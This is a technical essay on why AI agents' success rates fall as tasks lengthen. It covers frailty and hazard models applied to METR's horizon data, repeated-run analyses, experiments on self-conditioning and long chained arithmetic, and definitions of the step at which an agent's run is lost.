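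In the model, each person has a frailty, z, which multiplies a hazard common to everyone. A person with a frailty of 2 has twice the standard risk of dying at every age. For agents, the task replaces the person, and the task's length in human working time replaces age. Every run of a task has the same z.

Two groups are enough to produce a misleading pattern. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This can happen even if no individual's risk falls. Some may have reformed while others are incorrigible, each with a constant risk. The incorrigible ones go back to prison early, so the reformed make up a growing share of those still free.

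The same thing happens in a suite where, at every task length, half the tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and half have a constant hazard of 1.0 per hour.

| Task length | Success on low-hazard tasks | Success on high-hazard tasks | Success overall | Pooled hazard per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.23 |
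| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 0.12 |

The pooled hazard is the average of the two hazards, weighted by each group's share of the runs that have not yet failed. At two hours, 86% of those runs are on low-hazard tasks, so the pooled hazard is 0.86 × 0.1 + 0.14 × 1.0 = 0.23. Someone who saw only the overall success rates would conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. If the hazard were constant, a 48% success rate at two hours would imply 23% at four hours, but the suite's rate is 34%.

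The falling hazard is still useful for prediction. An observer who doesn't know which kind of task the agent has, but knows that the agent has run for two hours without failing, should put the current hazard at 0.23 per hour and keep lowering that estimate as long as the run continues without failure. But the falling estimate doesn't mean that the work has become easier, or that a high-hazard task needs less supervision in its third hour than in its first.

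Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, give an exact rule for the size of the effect. The pooled hazard's rate of change equals the average rate of change of the individual hazards among the survivors, minus the variance of those hazards. In the example, the individual hazards never change and their initial variance is about 0.2, so the pooled hazard starts falling at about 0.2 per hour, per hour. A variance can't be negative, so differences between tasks can make a constant or rising hazard look as if it falls, but never the reverse.

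Real tasks come in more than two kinds. Demographers often assume that frailty follows a gamma distribution, partly because the distribution has a flexible shape and partly because the algebra stays simple. Let frailty have mean 1 and variance γ, let λ(t) be the hazard of a task with a frailty of 1, and let H(t) be that task's total hazard from the start up to t. Then, as Vaupel and colleagues showed,

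S(t) = (1 + γH(t))^(−1/γ)

pooled hazard = λ(t) / (1 + γH(t))

where S(t) is the success rate over all tasks of length t. With no variation between tasks, the pooled hazard is just λ(t). The more the tasks vary, the faster it falls below λ(t).

If every task has a constant hazard and γ is 1, the first formula becomes S(t) = 1 / (1 + λt), which is METR's logistic curve with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of 1/λ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of about 1, so its curve could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards. Those hazards would have to vary widely between tasks, with the 90th percentile about 22 times the 10th.

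### Hamilton's curves and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which has one more parameter than Ord's exponential:

P(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer, and at κ = 0.6 it drops by 24% with each doubling of length. Zhao reports that Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Newer models had lower hazards at every length but a similar κ.

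The shape matters little near the 50% horizon but a lot far from it. The table compares three Weibull shapes with the logistic curve for an agent whose 50% horizon is one hour.

| Curve | Success at 6 minutes | Success at 8 hours | 99% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weibull, κ = 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 84% | 9% | 3 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 | 74% | 22% | under 0.1 seconds |
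| Logistic, β = 1 | 91% | 11% | 36 seconds |

The third row is close to the results of METR's human baseliners, who still succeeded a little over 20% of the time on tasks eight times as long as their 50% length.

Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026 because κ was significantly below 1 for every model in Hamilton's fits. He noted that a curve which includes the exponential as a special case will always fit at least as well, so a better fit alone would not have convinced him.

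That evidence seems weaker than it sounds, because the agents worked on largely the same tasks. If those tasks differ in hazard, the pooled curve will flatten for every agent, so their agreement doesn't favour a hazard that declines over the course of each task over a mixture of easy and difficult tasks. The low human value has a similar problem, since the human data combine different people as well as different tasks.

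Ord was also unsure how far to trust the curves away from their middle. The logistic fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long, and he could not tell from the data which was right. He concluded that nobody knows the 99% horizons, although much useful work needs that level of reliability.

METR had the same difficulty in its note on modelling assumptions. When it fitted a range of reasonable curves to the results of Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The Weibull and METR's usual logistic predicted success on held-out groups of tasks about equally well. A few odd failures on very short tasks also had a surprisingly large effect on the fit. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the fitted curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell from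 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's record. So part of the apparent fall in hazard may come from occasional failures on trivial tasks rather than from what happens in the middle of long ones.

Several people answered the claim of a falling hazard by pointing to pooling, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote in 2025. Zhao credits one informal version of the argument to Pranay Mahendrakar and another to the documentation of a software package by Ranadhir Ghosh. An anonymous conference submission calls the falling hazard a pooling artefact. Zhao also simulated tasks, each with a constant hazard that differed from task to task. A Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a κ of 0.53, lower than any value Hamilton found for leading models.

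### What a horizon curve leaves open

The dispute is about k, a shape parameter that describes how the hazard changes within a task. It is easy to confuse with Hamilton's κ and METR's β, which describe the shapes of curves fitted to many tasks at once. In Zhao's model, a task of length t has a total hazard of z(t/s)^k, where z is the task's frailty. The hazard falls during the task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1.

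Zhao proves that a logistic horizon curve with slope β can come from any k that is at least β, but not from a smaller k. This follows the pattern of Vaupel and Missov's rule, in which differences between tasks can only lower the pooled hazard. A pooled curve therefore gives a lower bound on k but no upper bound. If β is 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising steeply. Likewise, a Weibull fit with a κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6.

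β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a published result is quick to check. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was almost exactly a quarter, so within the model its curve is compatible with a constant or rising hazard but hardly with a falling one. For Claude Opus 4.6, β was about 0.6, and the hazard could be constant, rising or falling.

### What a second run adds

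Running the same task twice brings in new information, because both runs share the task's frailty. A single run succeeds with probability e^(−zH(t)), where H(t) = (t/s)^k. Given the task, the runs are independent, so both succeed with probability e^(−2zH(t)). Doubling the total hazard has the same effect as making the task longer by a factor of 2^(1/k), since H(2^(1/k) × t) = 2H(t). This holds for every task whatever its frailty, and it therefore holds for the average over tasks:

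two-run success at length t = single-run success at length 2^(1/k) × t

In the suite with hazards of 0.1 and 1.0, k is 1 and the factor is 2. Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 48% of the time, as often as one run of a two-hour task does. The rule recovers the constant hazard even though the pooled hazard falls by more than half over those two hours.

The next table shows how much the possibilities differ for a horizon curve with β = 0.8. In every row, a single run at the 50% horizon has a 50% chance of success.

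| k | Hazard within a task | Two runs are like one run on a task longer by | Two-run success at the 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | Falls | 2.4 times | 33% |
| 1 | Constant | 2 times | 36% |
| 2 | Rises | 1.4 times | 43% |
| Very large | Almost all at the end | 1.0 times | Almost 50% |

The gaps are only a few percentage points, so it takes many tasks and many runs to see them. But whatever the exact formula for H(t), if the average hazard never increases as a task goes on, two runs must be at least as hard as one run on a task twice as long.

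### METR's repeated runs

Zhao applied this to the two sets of individual runs that METR has published, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. The sets share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent tests. For each model, Zhao estimated 1/k with a 95% interval. An interval wholly above 1 would be evidence that the hazard falls during a task, and one wholly below 1 that it rises.

In the hundreds of analyses that Zhao counts as evidence, which cover different subsets of tasks and different weightings, no model's interval lay wholly above 1. So METR's repeated runs show no sign of the falling hazard that Hamilton and Ord inferred from the pooled curves, though they don't rule it out.

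Among the strongest models in the data, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, most intervals lay wholly below 1. GPT-5's estimate in the newer set was 0.46, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.76, which corresponds to a k of about 2.2. The number of such models depends on which runs and tasks go into the analysis:

| Data used | Older set | Newer set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks with at least two runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
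| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people completed under timing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with an estimated human time | No estimate | 0 of 6 |

The second row takes one run from each of two batches, because runs launched together may share a server problem. Any such link makes them agree more than they should, which looks like a rising hazard. The result holds in the older set with this check. In the newer set, only five of the ten models had enough runs in separate batches.

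The last two rows are more troubling. METR could not get a valid human time for every task, so it relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the newer set. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured times, none of the ten models in the newer set had an interval below 1. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also moved. Across all qualifying models, the median of 1/k was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with measured times only and 0.98 with estimated times only. Part of the apparent rise may have come from combining two groups of tasks whose human times mean slightly different things. Errors in the human times are another possible cause, but Zhao could not identify which explanation was correct.

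The case for a falling hazard seems to have lost its main support. The older data suggest a rising hazard, but the evidence for one in the newer data seems fragile.

### Whether a long task begins like a short one

Even a solid estimate of k would describe what happens within a task only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. This prefix assumption is needed because each of METR's tasks has only one length. To say that the hazard rises between the first hour and the second, one has to compare one-hour tasks with different two-hour tasks and treat the one-hour tasks as if they were the first hour of the two-hour tasks.

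Suppose instead that an agent's hazard is constant within every task but twice as high per hour in two-hour tasks as in one-hour tasks. A two-hour task then carries four times the total hazard of a one-hour task. The repeated-run method would report a k of 2, which indicates a rising hazard, although the hazard doesn't rise within any task. The result therefore can't distinguish difficulty that grows faster than human time, which fits the view in this section, from errors that compound during a run.

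More data of the same kind would not test this assumption. Zhao shows that whenever success falls with length, one survival curve can be drawn through the results as if each short task were the opening of a longer one. If long tasks are in fact harder from the start, the curve is only steeper, so the results don't reveal the violation. A benchmark can test the assumption by using tasks of different lengths that open in the same way and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. In Zhao's own experiments, which ran the same arithmetic problems at two lengths, the assumption failed for both models.

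Nobody has run that test on METR's tasks. The assumption could plausibly fail there too, since a longer software task may well start with a larger codebase or longer instructions.

### How much tasks of the same length differ

The disagreement over k doesn't affect the finding that runs of the same task tend to end the same way. In Nguyen and Fithian's comparison, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets, compared with a predicted 60% or so. The prediction is that high because most tasks are far from an agent's horizon. If each of eight independent runs has a 95% chance of success, all eight succeed 66% of the time, but if each has a 50% chance, they all end the same way less than 1% of the time.

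Tasks near the horizon are therefore more informative. GPT-5 either always passed or always failed about two thirds of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. A wide spread of constant hazards across tasks would not fully explain this. With the spread that gives a logistic curve with β = 1, every success probability from 0 to 100% is equally common among tasks at the 50% horizon, and all eight runs would have the same result on only 22% of them. Zhao's estimate of k for GPT-5 is so far above 1 because of this extra agreement between runs.

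Some of the difficulty depends on which agent attempts which task. Nguyen and Fithian gave each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty shared by all systems, with an allowance for groups of similar tasks. They had to add a separate correlation because runs of the same system on the same task still had more similar results than expected from these abilities and difficulties. A task can thus be unusually hard for one agent and ordinary for another of similar overall ability, much as o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made mistakes on different moves of the same puzzle.

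The spread of difficulty matters most for high success rates. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which each task's difficulty is scattered around the value that its length predicts. An 80% horizon can then mean the length at which the agent would succeed 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty, or on a task picked at random. The random-pick horizon is shorter because the success rate can fall by up to 80 percentage points on harder tasks but rise by at most 20 on easier ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss put the typical horizon at 21 minutes and the random-pick horizon at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes.

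Moss concluded from this that METR had overstated 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. In the comments, Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's logistic curve averages over the tasks near each length, so its number is closer to the random-pick definition. Moss accepted that METR had not computed the typical horizon but doubted that it had computed the random-pick one either.

Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied by questioning the size of the spread. Barry had built a similar model using the random-pick definition, and its 80% horizons came out about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. Barry guessed that the results differed because Moss had mixed tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated ones. If an expert guesses one hour for a task that really takes four, the task will look unusually hard for its length although only its label is wrong. According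 to METR, 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, and 80% of single human attempts within a factor of three. Much of the apparent frailty could therefore be labeling error. Such error can make the agreement between runs of the same task look more surprising than it should, but it can't produce that agreement, because a wrong label doesn't make an agent pass or fail the same task eight times in a row.

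Retries help less when the same tasks stay difficult from one attempt to the next. In the suite with hazards of 0.1 and 1.0, an agent succeeds on 48% of its first attempts at two-hour tasks. If attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 73% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because tasks that fail once tend to fail again. With eight attempts it is 84%, compared with more than 99% if attempts were independent.

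### One hard step or difficulty throughout

A task with high frailty need not be hard from beginning to end. In one 50-step task, an agent might get 49 steps right every time and the remaining step right 30% of the time. In another, it might get each step right 97.6% of the time. A run of either task succeeds 30% of the time, so for any number of runs, both tasks have the same chance of producing a given number of passes.

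Repeated runs of a task, however many, can reveal only the product of the steps' probabilities, because the result of a run depends on the steps only through that product. In frailty terms, z measures a task's total hazard, not where in the task that hazard falls. Even perfect agreement between runs does not show where it falls, since a single impossible step would produce the same agreement.

So the strong evidence for persistent difficulty supports the view in this section about as well as it supports the view that a few hard steps decide the outcome. It does count against the simplest version of the small-slips view, in which all tasks of the same length are equally risky. The slips might still be small and scattered, but they would have to be much more frequent in some tasks than in others.

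As with profiles A and B, the two 50-step tasks would differ in how much help with a single step improved the results, and in whether failed runs kept failing at the same place. If the difficulty is spread over the task, the agent should also do badly on short excerpts from it, wherever they begin. METR's scores can't show any of these differences because they record only whether each run passed.

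## Do agents fail on long tasks made only of easy steps?

Hard steps can't explain why an agent fails as a task gets longer if every step is easy. The million-move Tower of Hanoi run showed that a system can complete a very long series of easy steps, but each model call in that run was given none of the earlier history. Models that keep their history do fail on long series of easy steps, and there are three possible explanations.

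If slips are independent, every step carries the same small risk wherever it comes in the task. Alternatively, a model may make more mistakes when its context (the text it is working from) already contains some of its own. Or steps may become harder in a longer task even when nothing has gone wrong, for instance because there is more text to search. Three experimental manipulations separate these explanations.

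| Explanation | Planting errors in the history | Keeping the history free of errors | Adding steps after the ones being scored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent slips | No effect | Accuracy stays level | No effect |
| Errors breed errors | Later steps get worse | Accuracy stays level | No effect |
| Steps get harder in longer tasks | No effect | Accuracy can still fall | The scored steps can get worse |

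### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues built a task that gives a model both the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan is the series of words the model receives, one per turn. On each turn, the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

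The experiment tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without writing out any reasoning. Every model except the two smallest was nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce that result.

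Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, even if that total was wrong. The fall therefore reflects new errors rather than old ones carried forward.

The models stayed nearly perfect when they only looked up words or only added two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and only kept a running total, accuracy fell slowly. It fell fastest when they had to both look up numbers and keep the total. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones with the same first-turn accuracy, a difference that a test of single steps would not have shown.

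Sinha and colleagues sampled several answers per turn from Gemma3 12B and took the most common one, but this voting was surprisingly little better than using a single answer. The same wrong answers probably recurred from sample to sample, unlike in the Tower of Hanoi.

### Errors planted in the history

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history lowers accuracy by itself. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose, which they call self-conditioning. Neither drop would have occurred if the models' slips were independent of what came before.

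Larger models largely avoided losing accuracy as the history grew longer, but errors in the history still affected them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, all answering without reasoning first, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. All three got worse as it filled with errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a history full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns reduced the effect. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the rechecking introduced new errors.

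Reasoning before answering made the biggest difference. At turn 100, Qwen3 models trained to reason first were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. The training may have led them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also deleted their earlier reasoning from the history, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, both of which may have helped. Gemma3 models without that training were still less accurate after wrong answers, even when prompted to think step by step.

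Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could sum with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six when they answered directly. If GPT-5 were equally likely to make an error at every addition, its error rate would be about one in 10,000.

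None of these models is newer than 2025, and later work suggests that reasoning only partly solves the problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave reasoning models a failed attempt at a problem before they tried it themselves. Their new solutions tended to repeat the structure of the failed one, even when it was labeled as wrong. The effect was strongest in smaller open models but also appeared in leading ones. *Pigeonholing* (2026) exposed models to wrong answers from their own earlier turns. GPT-4.1's performance on a spatial reasoning problem without such answers hardly predicted its performance on the same problem with two of them in context (a rank correlation of 0.13). The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

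These results are compatible with the running-sum experiment. A wrong total from an earlier turn gives a model little to imitate, but a failed attempt at the same problem gives it a whole argument to follow. An agent debugging a program usually has such attempts in its history, because it has already tried fixes that failed for the bug it is still working on.

### Sharper than the product rule

Independent slips would produce an exponential curve, but results on tasks even simpler than the running sum don't follow one. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on repeating one operation many times in a single answer, without tools. In one task the model replaced each letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet. In the others it added two long numbers or multiplied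 strings of symbols from quantum mechanics.

Hou and colleagues could reject the exponential for all 19 combinations of model and task. Success stayed high for short strings and then collapsed around a length that ranged from 7 to 344. They described the collapse with the formula

P = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

where N is the length, β₀ is the error rate for a single step and α is the factor by which the error rate grows with each added step. If α is 1, this is the ordinary exponential. The fitted values lay between 1.003 and 1.10, but even a small excess over 1 matters at length. The table takes β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.02 and compares the result with a constant error rate that gives the same success at 100 steps.

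| Steps | Constant error rate | Growing error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 70% | 88% |
| 100 | 49% | 49% |
| 200 | 24% | 0.003% |

Pooling different problems only flattens a curve, so differences between problems can't explain the collapse. Hou and colleagues suggest that the error rate grows because earlier errors affect later steps, but their curves don't show the cause. The error rate in their formula depends on the total length of the string, and the curve would look the same if every letter, including the first, were harder to get right in a longer string. Three other formulas fitted the results about as well.

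### What gets harder as a run goes on

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B, a small model run without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per turn. For each record, it had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a short code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared earlier, it had to mark the record as a duplicate instead.

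In 8,000 steps across 20 runs, the model never miscounted. It got the code or the sum wrong on about 0.4% of steps, and that rate changed little from beginning to end. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to independent slips. At that rate, the chance of success would halve roughly every 160 steps. But the hazard of misjudging whether a record was a duplicate rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

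That rise came from the task rather than from a general decline in the model's performance. Late in a run, the model was no worse at spotting a code that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier. It did miss many codes from 150 or 300 steps back, and gaps that long can only occur late. It also marked new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 chances during the first half and 39 times in 3,740 during the second, perhaps because it had more stored codes to confuse them with. So a step that looks the same at turn 20 and turn 350 may be harder at turn 350.

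Self-conditioning could still have contributed, since some runs already contained errors. Serval therefore recounted using only steps with no errors before them, and the rise remained. But this left just five late errors on each of the two machines that ran the experiment, so the result is only suggestive.

An error lasted in a different way in the counter task. Serval changed one of the model's own counts to a number that was too high by 10, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, every later count would be correct, because the model kept adding one. A single error can therefore make the final result wrong without making any later step less accurate, and we can't distinguish this from self-conditioning using only an end-of-run score. When each message began with a reminder of the true count, the model recovered within two steps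 in every run.

### The same steps inside a longer task

A stricter test keeps the steps fixed and changes only what comes after them. Zhao did this in four experiments on chained arithmetic, with the main analyses fixed in advance. The model gets a starting value x₀ and two lists of numbers, a and b, and computes

xₖ = aₖ × xₖ₋₁ + bₖ

for each step k in turn. Every value is a single digit. The 24-step version of a problem is exactly the first half of the 48-step version, so any difference on those first 24 steps must come from the longer task around them.

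In the pilot, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times in a 24-step version and eight times in a 48-step version, reasoning before it answered. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short version, but got the same 24 steps right in 573 of 800 runs (72%) of the long one. It did better with the short version on 65 problems, worse on 17 and equally well on 18. One fresh set of problems gave gaps of 14 and 13 percentage points under different sampling settings, and another gave a gap of 9.5. This is direct evidence that the prefix assumption can fail, and readings of METR's repeated runs depend on that assumption.

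Most of the failures came just before the halfway point. In one experiment, among runs in which steps 1 to 18 were right, the model failed somewhere in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when those steps ended the task and in 13.4% when the task continued. Wrong answers on earlier steps therefore can't explain the gap. Neither can independent slips, because their rate wouldn't depend on whether more steps followed. The model might have made mistakes in its private reasoning and later corrected them, but the longer task would still have to explain why it made more of them.

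The second 24 steps went much worse than the first 24. If the chance of failing at each step had stayed constant within each problem, the pilot's 72% success rate at step 24 would imply a rate of at least 51% at step 48. Based on Zhao's figures, the actual rate was at most about 22%.

To find out what made the longer task harder, Zhao changed one feature at a time. One version kept the short lists but added an instruction to output only the first 24 values. Another kept that instruction but used lists of 48 numbers, so the model had more input but no more steps to report. The full task used the 48-number lists and asked for all 48 values. Zhao then repeated the comparison with a second model, gpt-oss-20b, using 48 and 96 steps because that model had almost no trouble with shorter chains.

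| Change | Accuracy lost by Qwen3-8B (points) | Accuracy lost by gpt-oss-20b (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding the instruction | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Doubling the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for twice as many steps, without the instruction | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

For Qwen3-8B, nearly all of the loss came from the longer lists, which added just 144 tokens to the prompt, far too few to strain the model's capacity for long text. The model may have had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list. It also wrote about 1.4 times as much when the lists were longer, and the extra output may itself have caused errors. Zhao could not separate these two explanations.

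The second model also lost accuracy when it had more steps to report. It gave no readable answer in 69 of the 800 longest runs, which accounts for some of the loss, but most of the loss remained after Zhao excluded such runs. Its errors were also less confined to the end of the shared steps than the first model's. On steps 25 to 30, it failed in 7.2% of runs when it had to report 96 steps and in 1.6% when it had to report 48.

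Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct value of x₂₄. The failure rate for each group of six steps then fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in the original 24-step task. So the later steps were not difficult in themselves. The fresh start shortened the lists, removed the earlier reasoning and supplied a correct intermediate value, and any of these changes might have helped.

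The effect still appeared when Zhao wrote out every expression in full, so that no step needed an earlier result. The model got every step through step 24 right in 99.9% of the short runs, and that rate was 3.6 points lower in the long runs.

The experiments also show that end-of-task scores can exaggerate how much the hazard rises during a task. Zhao applied the repeated-run method to the final results of short and long chains, as one would have to with METR's data. In one experiment this gave a k of 5.2, where k above 1 means the hazard rises. Tracking the steps within the long runs gave a k of 3.6. The first estimate was higher because it included some of the extra difficulty of longer tasks as well as the rise in hazard during them.

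### Less reasoning for each part

A model may also spread its effort too thinly. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated questions into one prompt. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts, and measured the baseline in new runs so that lucky streaks in the selection could not inflate the loss. Accuracy per question still fell by more than the error rates on single questions could explain. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points on graduate-level science questions when it received ten at once. Some small open models lost much more, but there was no loss on two sets of questions that needed little reasoning.

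Nearly all responses fitted easily within the models' context limits, but the models reasoned less about each question when the prompt contained more of them. In the open models, reasoning tokens per question fell roughly in proportion to k^−0.54, where k here is the number of questions in the prompt. With ten questions, each got about 29% of the reasoning it would have received alone. Easy and difficult questions lost about the same share. Easy questions still got more reasoning than they needed, but those that needed long reasoning got too little and accounted for most of the failures.

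Each model tended to fail on the same questions. For a given model, the losses on individual questions correlated at 0.81 between prompts of different sizes, but at only 0.24 between models. Li and colleagues call a question fragile if it looks easy when tested alone but becomes difficult when the prompt contains other questions. Which questions are fragile depends on the model.

This complicates the contrast between many slips and a few hard steps, because a run could fail at a few hard steps that the task's length had made harder. In profile B, which has three hard steps at 80% success each, adding 50 easy steps barely lowers overall success from 50% if the success rates on the hard steps stay the same. If the longer task also cut each of those rates to 70%, overall success would be 33%.

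Shrinking effort can't explain all of Zhao's results. On the arithmetic chains, Qwen3-8B wrote more per step in the longer task (195 tokens instead of 144). On the separate expressions it wrote slightly less (48 tokens instead of 54), as Li and colleagues' account would predict. Training also matters, since in the open model OLMo 3 7B, a final stage of reinforcement learning reduced the loss of accuracy without changing how much the reasoning shrank.

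### From puzzles to agents

None of these experiments involved an agent acting in an environment, and such an agent would avoid some of the failures. An agent asked to sum 2,000 numbers would write a short program. It could also run tests and notice many of its own errors, which a model reciting totals cannot do.

Tool output probably also makes failure more likely, because it piles up in an agent's context and most of it is irrelevant to the next step. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the counter that had never failed went wrong in all 20 runs. In a shorter version of the test, it went wrong in 15 of 20 runs with the text alone and in none when a reminder of the exact current count followed the text. However, the experimenter supplied those reminders, and a working agent would need its own reliable source for them. The result also comes from one small model that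 did not reason.

An agent's errors also persist outside its context. If it edits the wrong file, the file stays wrong even if the edit is deleted from the agent's history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from planted histories with no environment behind them. As its title indicates, deleting the record of an error can do harm while the error's effects remain. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed agent runs and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that keeps failing in the same way may be responding to the same broken environment each time, which the notes can't rule out.

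Starting afresh therefore fixes less for agents than it does for arithmetic. Li and colleagues recommend handing demanding steps to a second agent with an empty context, which should restore the reasoning those steps need. But Zhao's fresh start began from a value known to be correct, whereas a second agent may inherit a wrong intermediate result. In that case the task has already failed, even though the agent starts with a clean history.

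Newer agents' success rates still fall sharply over a few long stages. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) split command-line tasks into segments and recorded how many runs passed each one. The average pass rate per segment was 88% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 74% for GLM-5.3-Flash, which compounded to 47% and 16% over six segments. These figures don't show that the failure rate is constant across segments, because the averages are geometric means, which compound to the overall pass rate however much the segments differ. The segments were also not all easy. Of the 90 tasks that all six models attempted, 29 were solved by none of them.

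## How the step that lost a run is identified

Pass rates don't show where in a run an agent failed. To see whether failures cluster at a few steps, researchers have to identify the step responsible for each failure. They define that step in several ways, and their methods range from reading the run to restarting the agent hundreds of times.

### Definitions that pick different steps

Under the loosest definition, the step that lost a run is its first mistake, whether or not the agent later recovers. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. Neutral steps were reasonable exploration that did not advance the task. Once an agent made an error, every later step that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it. Successful runs also contained wrong steps, between 4% and 14% of the total depending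 on the benchmark, so a run can succeed despite a first mistake.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition of a decisive error that Zhang and colleagues gave for Who&When: the earliest error whose correction would have led to success. Taken literally, this is the first mistake in nearly every failed run, because the definition assumes that all later actions go right too. In practice, annotators also judge which mistakes matter. Those who labelled Who&When looked for the most serious mistakes, and Qi and colleagues told their annotators to skip any mistake that the agent later repaired.

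Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, look instead for the earliest failure from which the agent never recovers. They describe a Who&When run in which this definition leads to a different step from the one originally labeled. The original label marked an error from which the system recovered by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the system relied on a file path it had made up.

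Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, mark three moments in each failed run. One is lock-in, the point after which no recovery is observed, though recovery may still have been possible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use a stricter test and look for the earliest action after which even the correct actions can no longer reach the goal. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, look for the step at which the agent's own chance of success falls most, rather than for a mistake.

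An invented run shows how much these definitions can differ. An agent has ten steps to find out how many people visited a museum in 2023 and enter the number in a form that accepts only one answer. At the start, it has a 60% chance of success.

| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards | Definition that picks the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Opens the museum's list of annual reports | 60% | |
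| 2 | Opens the 2022 report by mistake | 58% | First mistake |
| 3 | Notices the year and returns to the list | 60% | |
| 4 | Overlooks the 2023 report and concludes that it isn't there | 50% | Decisive error |
| 5 | Finds a scanned copy on another website | 20% | Largest drop |
| 6 | Reads the number from the wrong column | 8% | Earliest failure never recovered from |
| 7 | Finds a news article with a different number | 10% | |
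| 8 | Decides that the article is wrong | 1% | Lock-in |
| 9 | Submits the form | 0% | Goal out of reach |
| 10 | Reports that the task is done | 0% | |

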